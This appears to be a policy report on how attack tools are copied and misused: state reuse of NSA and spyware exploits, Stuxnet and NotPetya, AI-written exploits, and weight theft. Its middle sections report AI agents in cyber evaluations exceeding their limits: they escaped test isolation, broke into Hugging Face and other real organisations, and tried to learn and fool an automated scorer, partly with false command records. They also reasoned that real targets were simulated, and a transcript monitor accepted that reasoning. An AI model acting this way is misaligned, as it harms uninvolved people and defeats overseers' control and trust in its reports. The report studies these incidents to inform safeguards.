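Lechtik and Grossman concluded that Buckeye had probably recorded an NSA attack on a Chinese machine it was monitoring, but wrote that they could not prove this "beyond any doubt". Symantec also thought recorded traffic was the most likely source, ahead of a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider. Buckeye never used the NSA's software for managing its tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces of the collection. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar was also newer than the leaked one. Symantec thought the implant's original authors might have added the extra layer that disguised its code, while Check Point attributed that layer to Buckeye.

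Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* reported that Symantec said it had never before seen a group recover unknown exploits used against it and use them to attack others. CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's cyber security team, was more cautious and said it was not known how Buckeye got the tool.

Microsoft fixed the shared flaw in March 2017, in the same set of patches that stopped EternalBlue. Buckeye had been using it for at least 11 months by then, and one of the group's first known victims was in Belgium, an American ally.

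### Jian

*The Story of Jian*, a Check Point report by Itkin and Cohen (2021), showed that the Chinese group APT31 had copied its Jian exploit from EpMe, an Equation Group exploit that existed by 2013. Jian lets an intruder who already has limited access to a Windows computer take full control of it. The security team of Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31.

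Two teams can find the same flaw by chance, so Itkin and Cohen looked for shared details that had no effect on whether the exploit worked. Both programs created a window named "h", used the same coordinates and print job number, and contained the same two-character string, which colleagues fluent in Chinese, Korean and Japanese found meaningless. Both also arranged a set of fake objects in memory the same way, although other arrangements would have worked. Both teams might have copied a third program, but Itkin and Cohen found no trace of one and thought it unlikely.

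Mistakes in Jian show that APT31 copied the Equation Group's EpMe, not the reverse. Jian contained special instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe shared a module with another Equation Group exploit that did work on Windows 2000, and APT31's programmers had apparently copied the module without knowing which parts they needed. They also left in a test message about an "overflow", a different kind of programming error from the one the exploit used. The window name "h" appears in Equation Group exploits going back to 2008.

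The core of Jian is dated October 2014. Programmers can fake such dates, but Microsoft had patched the flaw and described the attack before the Shadow Brokers released EpMe in April 2017, so APT31 did not copy it from the public release. How the group got EpMe is less clear. It had the actual files, in versions for both 32-bit and 64-bit Windows, and could not have rebuilt them from a partial recording. APT31 may have captured them during an NSA operation against a Chinese target or on a third party's network that it was also watching. It may instead have broken into the Equation Group's own servers, which would make Jian a case of theft.

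### Exploits from NSO and Intellexa

Between November 2023 and July 2024, hackers planted code on two Mongolian government websites to attack visitors' phones. Google linked the attacks to APT29, a Russian state group, with moderate confidence (Lecigne, 2024, *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*). One reason was that the program used to steal login data from iPhones matched one from a 2021 campaign that Google also suspected was Russian.

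The iPhone exploit triggered its flaw with exactly the same code as an exploit that the spyware vendor Intellexa had used in September 2023. The two also shared a set of supporting programs, which makes independent invention very unlikely. The differences were small. When the Russian version failed, it reported the problem to its operators and tried to crash the browser, whereas Intellexa's sent the user to a harmless website.

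The evidence for the Chrome exploit is weaker. Google had caught NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, using the same flaw in May 2024. The Russian hackers' July exploit triggered the flaw in a very similar way, but it worked on three versions of Chrome, while NSO's worked on versions 107 to 124. Lecigne judged that the hackers had adapted NSO's exploit. They might also have learned something from the patch, which was available by then.

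According to Lawfare, Lecigne told TechCrunch that the Russians had probably bought or stolen the exploits rather than recreated them. NSO said it does not sell to Russia. Google told The Record that it did not know how the group had acquired the exploits or whether either vendor had knowingly sold them. The case shows that state hackers reuse other people's exploits, but it is poor evidence that they recover them from attacks.

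### How long copied code stays useful

Some experts doubt that copying matters much. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, cyber weapons work only for a short while, so their makers must keep producing new ones. Attacking is easy only for organisations with the skill to manage complex technology, according to the Belfer Center's summary of Rebecca Slayton's research. Buchanan noted that some code, probably including the Stuxnet worm, is so closely tailored to one target that it is nearly useless elsewhere. But Baram (2018) argued in *The Theft and Reuse of Advanced Offensive Cyber Weapons* that reusing a stolen vulnerability costs less than finding a new one.

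The dates support the doubters only in part:

| Copy | Original | First sign of the copy | Patch for the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemstour (Buckeye) | First use unknown | March 2016 | March 2017 |
| Jian (APT31) | Existed by 2013, first use unknown | October 2014 | March 2017 |
| iPhone exploit (suspected APT29) | Intellexa, September 2023 | November 2023 | Before the reuse |
| Chrome exploit (suspected APT29) | NSO, May 2024 | July 2024 | Before the reuse |

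The hackers reused both vendors' exploits about two months after the first use. By then patches existed, so they could reach only people who had not updated their phones.

Nobody outside the agencies knows how long after their first use the two NSA-linked tools were copied, because that first use is secret. But Buckeye had almost a year to use its working copy before Microsoft patched the flaw, and APT31 had more than two years. Copied code soon stops working if someone reports the flaw it exploits, but the Equation Group's flaws stayed secret, so both the originals and the copies kept working.

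Even after a patch was released, someone kept using Bemstour until at least September 2018, long after Buckeye seemed to have stopped. Symantec does not know whether the group had given it to others.

Buckeye needed real skill to adapt the code. Its programmers had to work out parts of Windows that Microsoft had never documented, and the version for 64-bit computers appeared six months after the first attack. Lechtik and Grossman still thought the group had spent only a fraction of what the original cost. APT31 succeeded with less understanding, and the iPhone exploit needed hardly any changes. But these copies all worked, and researchers rarely see the ones a group gives up on, so the known cases probably make copying look easier than it is.

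### What an AI-run attack exposes

An AI system that carries out an attack usually runs on the attacker's servers or through a company's online service, so the target can record the exploits and commands it receives, as in any other attack, but not the model's weights. PROMPTSPY, an implant for Android phones, works this way. According to the security company Zafran, it queries Google's Gemini model to interpret the phone's screen and choose what to do next. An engineer who recovers PROMPTSPY gets its code and perhaps its instructions to the model, but not Gemini. An attacker who installs a model inside the target's network, perhaps because that network has no internet connection, risks letting the target copy the weights as well.

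In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit that got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook formatting and made-up severity score. The Next Web adds that Google does not believe the model was Gemini. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and it was patched before the group could carry out its planned mass attack. The recovered code was enough to fix the flaw, but it did not enable Google to produce more exploits like it.

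AI may also make attackers care less about exposing their exploits. An agency that spent months writing an exploit has a strong reason to use it sparingly. If a model can write another in a day, the agency loses little when a target recovers one. The recovered exploit is still just as dangerous to others who run the same software, and they may face more exposed flaws if operators start to treat exploits as disposable.

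### AI and the rebuilding of exploits

Rebuilding an exploit from a patch, as Northmoor's attackers did, used to take specialists weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 disclosed flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. In an early sign of change, one GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of disclosed flaws, while GPT-3.5 and commercial scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

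Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's models, which had no internet access, 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. The models first had to crash the old version in a way that did not affect the patched one. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, managed this for 2 of the patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview then wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours. It finished the first in less than an hour, 18 days before Mozilla would have sent the patched browser to users.

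Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from 21 patches that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Each cost about $2,000 in computing fees. None of the other models completed one.

Anthropic was testing its own models, and for the tests it switched off the safeguards on those it sells to the public. The Firefox exploits ran against only the part of the browser that executes web code, and the Windows exploits help only someone who already has access to the machine. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the study's central result is hard to dismiss, because its automatic checks required each exploit to work on the old version and were meant to rule out cheating.

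Others have done similar work with products anyone can buy. A researcher writing for Origin used Anthropic's publicly available agent software to build a system that turns Microsoft's monthly patches into verified demonstrations of the flaws they fix. Zafran reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

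Real attacks are also coming sooner. Digital Today reports that attackers hit Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after a flaw was disclosed. Another program, Marimo, was attacked in less than ten hours. Neither case proves that the attackers used AI. The average time to exploitation has been falling for seven years, so part of the decline came before models could do this work.

Anthropic did not test whether its models could rebuild an exploit from recorded traffic or a captured implant, as Buckeye apparently did. Rebuilding one this way should often be easier than starting from a patch, because the recording contains an attack that worked, though encryption or gaps could make it harder. A recovered zero-day is also more useful than an exploit built from a patch, since it works on every machine that runs the vulnerable version. The target's engineers could use the same models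 to identify the flaw and report it, which would protect everyone else. Buckeye could have reported the flaw in 2016 but kept it for its own attacks.

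## Attack tools that go beyond their targets

Buckeye probably got the NSA's code by watching a machine the NSA had targeted. Two self-spreading programs, Stuxnet and NotPetya, reached computers far outside the places they targeted and did very different amounts of damage there. In 2026, AI models being tested broke into the systems of several outside organisations, using attacks that no programmer had written beforehand.

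### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Researchers and journalists generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm's makers designed it to spread through USB drives and local networks until someone carried it inside. This also spread it to many computers outside the plant. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

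Nearly all of those computers kept working. Before it interfered with anything, Stuxnet looked for certain Siemens industrial controllers connected to an arrangement of motor drives that matched the equipment at Natanz. Otherwise, it only tried to spread. One infected USB drive could pass it to three computers at most, and the worm stopped spreading after a fixed date in June 2012. The American oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network and reported no damage.

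The escape still caused problems. Owners of infected computers had to clean them, and the worm's wide spread made discovery more likely. A security firm in Belarus found it in June 2010. Anyone could then study it, and criminals' own programs soon exploited one of the same Windows flaws.

Russia's military intelligence service launched the NotPetya worm against Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes, and sent the worm to M.E.Doc's customers as an update. Inside a company's network, NotPetya spread with the NSA's leaked EternalBlue exploit. It also used passwords it found on infected machines, which let it reach computers that had Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue. The worm scrambled the data on infected computers and demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files.

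The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and put its loss at up to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who argued that their policies did not cover an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. Merck also had to borrow doses of its own HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, a figure that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. This is a rough estimate, not a sum of audited losses. NotPetya also spread to Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Rosneft said it had switched to a backup system and kept producing oil.

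Researchers disagree about whether NotPetya had limits. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) write that its makers designed it to confine its damage to Ukraine. It did start from Ukrainian software, M.E.Doc, and it looked for new victims inside the network it had entered, whereas WannaCry also tried random internet addresses. But NotPetya did not check a machine's country or owner before destroying its data, so a company with one office in Ukraine and a single worldwide network could lose computers everywhere. The attackers had the means to be more selective. The security firm ESET found that their hidden access to M.E.Doc collected the official registration number of each firm that used it.

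| | Stuxnet | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it spread | USB drives and local networks | Local networks and the open internet | Local networks, by exploit and stolen passwords |
| Check before doing damage | Specific industrial equipment | None for owner or country | None for owner or country |
| Built-in stop | An end date, and three computers per USB drive | A kill switch, apparently by accident | None for the outbreak as a whole |

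Checking for the intended target before doing damage made the biggest difference. Stuxnet's limits on spreading worked badly, and it reached tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, but it did not destroy their data. NotPetya's makers relied on where they released it to contain it, which failed because company networks cross borders. A check like Stuxnet's is hard to build, though, because its makers had to know the equipment at Natanz in detail. An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole economy has no similarly narrow target to specify in the code. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, with modest changes to their code, could have done about $100 billion of damage.

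### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of the systems that run its live service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, meaning programs in which a model chooses and carries out its own steps. The company did not know whose agents they were. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

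OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. They were being tested on ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the agents used previously unknown flaws to get around its controls.

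The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The Decoder reports that the company's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

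Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace theirs. It did not report the financial cost. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

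OpenAI invited outside reviewers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

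Many of these agents had a task that nobody could complete. In ExploitGym, each agent must use a specified flaw, and the developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through that flaw. The agents looked for ways to cheat and found one in under four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). This let them work out any flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

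METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's first account said they were searching for test solutions. OpenAI had not included the check in its own version of the test, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting their flags on the first day.

The agents often recognised that they had gone too far. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized," but concluded that it still needed the solution, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that more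 than 90% joined in.

### Two months of warning signs

The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get internet access to fetch them and failed. Four days later another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file, and others began to use the same service for messages. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but the information did not reach the people who later handled the July outage.

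On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents used the internal service so heavily that it crashed. The security team found that someone had gained administrator control of it, removed the access, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

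After Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, other agents spent six more days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to the breach at Hugging Face, which had published its account four days earlier.

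OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its researchers tested the system after improving it with lessons from the incident, so the result somewhat overstates how well it works. An alert alone would not have been enough. On 27 June people received one, understood much of what was happening, and let the run continue.

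### Four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first review had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

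All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which the July post names as Irregular. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve a flag. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Nobody had told it which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | Once signs showed that the target was real |
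|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has analysed this case less closely |
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Argued itself back to the view that it was in a simulation |
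| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the real site in four separate runs, at first mistaking it for the fictional company's, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but in two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise anyway.

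Mythos 5 affected people it had not sought out by uploading its package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into a database. Like NotPetya, the package had no effective check on whose machine it was running on.

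Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet it saw was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When real systems began to install the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were part of the exercise.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had not noticed them either, although each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

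The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests of Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. According to Axios, Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

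### Faulty tests or misaligned models

In July Anthropic attributed its incidents mostly to mistakes in how people had set up and supervised the tests. The models had an open connection, so they did not need to break out. They were told to attack something and were wrongly told that everything they could reach was simulated. Such tests normally include realistic details, so a target that looked real was not necessarily real. The models kept to their assigned task and did not hide what they were doing, and the newest one stopped when it became clear that the target was not simulated.

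Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. Its researchers had treated the models' written reasoning as a record of what the models believed, and now thought that was a mistake. They went back to points in the original runs, changed the evidence the model saw, and let it continue. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, stronger signs of reality should have made it stop. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

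The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run, without the surrounding context. Those copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm to others. Tests of the model's internal activity weakly supported this conclusion.

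The other models gave mixed results. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident. The internal research model's decision to stop had been Anthropic's best evidence of progress, but the model usually continued the attack in reruns, so the first result may have been luck.

At OpenAI, the agents' instructions clearly limited them to the flaw they had been given. They got around technical barriers and often described the attack as out of scope in their own reasoning, so a false belief about a simulation can't explain what they did. METR also found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false records of commands, which agents had created while testing ways to fool the scorer. The cases it found were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt notes that the agents seldom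 seemed to be trying to deceive people.

OpenAI accepts that the behaviour was misaligned and traces part of it to training. When the tools for a training task did not work, some agents probed their surroundings for another way, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks it could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to get a better score. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations.

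There is also good evidence of operational failure at OpenAI. The tasks were often impossible, the monitors were off, and staff had let an earlier run continue. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That result matters less for people who build attack tools, because they will want to remove many of those restrictions.

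The outside review also has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates under review and could remove confidential material from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts because they were so long, and it found errors in the model's work. METR's central findings are still well supported, because the messages on the board survive and OpenAI describes much the same events, though it had reason to prefer a milder account. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

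Bad test design explains how the models reached other people's systems, and misaligned behaviour explains why so many of them attacked once they were there. A laboratory can prevent most such harm by fixing the test design, since a cyber evaluation can usually run without internet access. A military or intelligence agency using a model against a foreign network can't isolate the model in this way, so it has to rely much more on the model to recognise the right target and leave other systems alone.

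Stuxnet's programmers used a fixed check for industrial equipment to do that. Mythos 5 also made a kind of check when it considered whether the internet was real, but it could reason its way into rejecting the answer.

### What the firms changed

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its newest models. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios reported that OpenAI had also delayed the release of its Astra model and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task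 is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its search began. It built a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now agree to several rules. Their test environments should have no internet access by default, and they should confirm this before every evaluation. They should check that each task has a solution, state which systems are off limits, and monitor the run as it happens. They should also set boundaries through instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, because a claim that it has no internet access may turn out to be false.

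These measures directly address the causes of the July incidents, but the behaviour has not gone away. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not apply to real systems.

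Anthropic found that its new live blocking would reliably catch such behaviour, but that a separate monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor, like the model, had accepted the argument that nothing was real.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled worms

In the 2026 incidents, the companies were trying to measure their models, not to hurt anyone. Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if AI helped people who do want to cause damage build worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. They argue that the main obstacle is obtaining what they call an elite exploit, which spreads without any action by the user, gives the attacker extensive remote control of a machine, and works on widely used software. EternalBlue was one, and two groups had built it into worms within about two months of its leak.

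One study combined a simple model of attackers' abilities, willingness and likely damage with a survey of cyber security experts and experienced forecasters. Respondents considered a scenario in which an AI model with public weights and no safeguards had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full time, to develop an elite exploit within three months.

In the risk model, those conditions raise expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one attack in 2026 costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

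These estimates are conditional, and the condition had not been met when the authors wrote. They note that nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. The more limited Firefox and Windows exploits that Mythos wrote for Xiao and colleagues also fall short of the definition. But the median expert had expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. The authors now consider both dates conservative.

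The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and they had read an earlier version of the report, which may have drawn their answers towards the report's. The damage figures rely heavily on two attacks from 2017 that used the same leaked exploit. It is also hard to know how much defenders would gain from the same models. If AI helps software makers find and patch the worst flaws first, fewer elite exploits will be left to find, although patches can be slow to reach the machines that need them, as the NHS's experience with WannaCry shows.

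The claim that elite exploits are the main obstacle fits older worms, which repeat one method on every machine, but an AI agent can try a different method on each. Claude got into real companies through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, and OpenAI's agents combined leaked credentials with several new flaws. Neither approach would infect 200,000 computers in a day, but a group without an elite exploit could still do serious damage this way, and the GovAI estimates omit most of that risk.

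### Military AI cyber agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous AI weapons for attacking computer networks are technically feasible, and that rivalry between states and the nature of cyberspace make them a credible route to catastrophe. They propose political agreements, defensive AI systems, and ways to keep essential services running without computers.

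The Hugging Face incident came a year later and supports parts of this argument. The agents worked for days without human direction, found new flaws and moved through several connected systems. They also divided up the work, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. A military could probably build a system to do deliberately what these agents did by accident in a test.

It is less clear that such a system would escape its owner's control for long. A worm is a small program that runs on almost any computer, but the most capable AI models need expensive specialised hardware. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own machines throughout, and when many of their runs ended at once on 12 July, the attack lost all its main coordinators and faded. The agents also interfered with each other. To keep running without its makers, a military agent would have to find enough suitable hardware in other people's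 data centres and use it unnoticed, or rely on a much smaller and probably weaker model. Both will become easier if capable models continue to shrink.

A state might also control these systems more tightly than the paper suggests, as Novotny has promised for Cyber Command. But in June, OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop their agents and an alert that something was wrong, and they still judged that the run could go on. A military operator in the middle of an attack would have even more reason not to stop, because the tool is supposed to cause suspicious activity on other people's networks.

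## What can be stolen or misused when the tool is an AI model

The attack on Hugging Face faded when many of the agents' runs ended, because the models behind them ran on OpenAI's own computers. If someone had copied the weights and run them elsewhere, OpenAI could not have shut those copies down.

Patching a flaw stops an exploit from working on every machine where the patch is installed, but it doesn't disable copied model weights. Whoever holds the weights can use them to look for another flaw after each fix, for as long as the model can find flaws that others have missed.

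Besides the weights, an AI attack programme can lose control of the software that lets the model act, its records of the flaws the model has found and the exploits it has written, and its access to a model that runs on another organisation's computers.

### Copied weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without its maker, but needs powerful hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so the model would need at least three such servers, or two if its user compressed each parameter to half a byte. An intelligence agency can buy these servers, and a well-funded criminal gang could rent them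 through a front company. Companies that keep their models' weights private rarely publish the models' sizes, so a stolen model might need more or less hardware than this.

Using the model can then be cheap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download its weights. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built attacks on six recent releases of Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The attacks only required a victim to load a web page.

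A thief can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer's other defences, such as monitoring users and banning accounts, work only on its own service.

Weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. Neither model was very useful for hacking. Nobody has publicly reported the theft of weights from a model as capable as Mythos, though the CIA and Trenchant cases show that a victim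 can take years to notice a theft.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights. It defines five security levels (SL) by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
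| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At the time, RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and that laboratories would need help from governments to get there.

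In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls. It said these should stop sophisticated attackers, but excluded states and some sophisticated insiders from that claim. That puts the model's security somewhere between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses the same scale, and recommends SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for dangerous cyber skill and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to protect against insiders and outside non-state attackers.

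None of these commitments extends to stopping a determined intelligence service, the thief with the most to gain from a model that breaks into networks. SL2 looks particularly low for such a model, because stopping even someone like Williams, who had inside access and a foreign buyer, would take SL3.

One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy 2.8 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3's weights at one byte per parameter, in about six hours. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 26 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a portable drive, as Williams did. The CIA's task force thought Schulte might have taken as much as 34 terabytes, about 12 times the size of those weights.

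### Stolen software and stored findings

The software around a model needs little computing power of its own, and a thief can run it with an open-weight model. The owner cannot get the stolen software back, but it goes out of date.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, when someone packaged a public release incorrectly. Copies spread on GitHub within hours, and Anthropic requested their removal but could not get them all taken down. The company said the release exposed no customer data or credentials. The code did not include Claude's weights, so anyone who copied it still needed access to a model.

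Stored findings are the easiest of the four to use. A list of unpatched flaws with working exploits fits on a memory stick, and a small gang could use it with an ordinary laptop. The lists are also getting longer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders who received Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anyone who steals such a list knows where to attack until patches reach users.

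This is also the loss that the owner can best repair, once it learns of the theft, by telling the product makers about every flaw on the list. An agency with a good model should find disclosure easier than the NSA did with EternalBlue, because it can use the model to look for replacement flaws.

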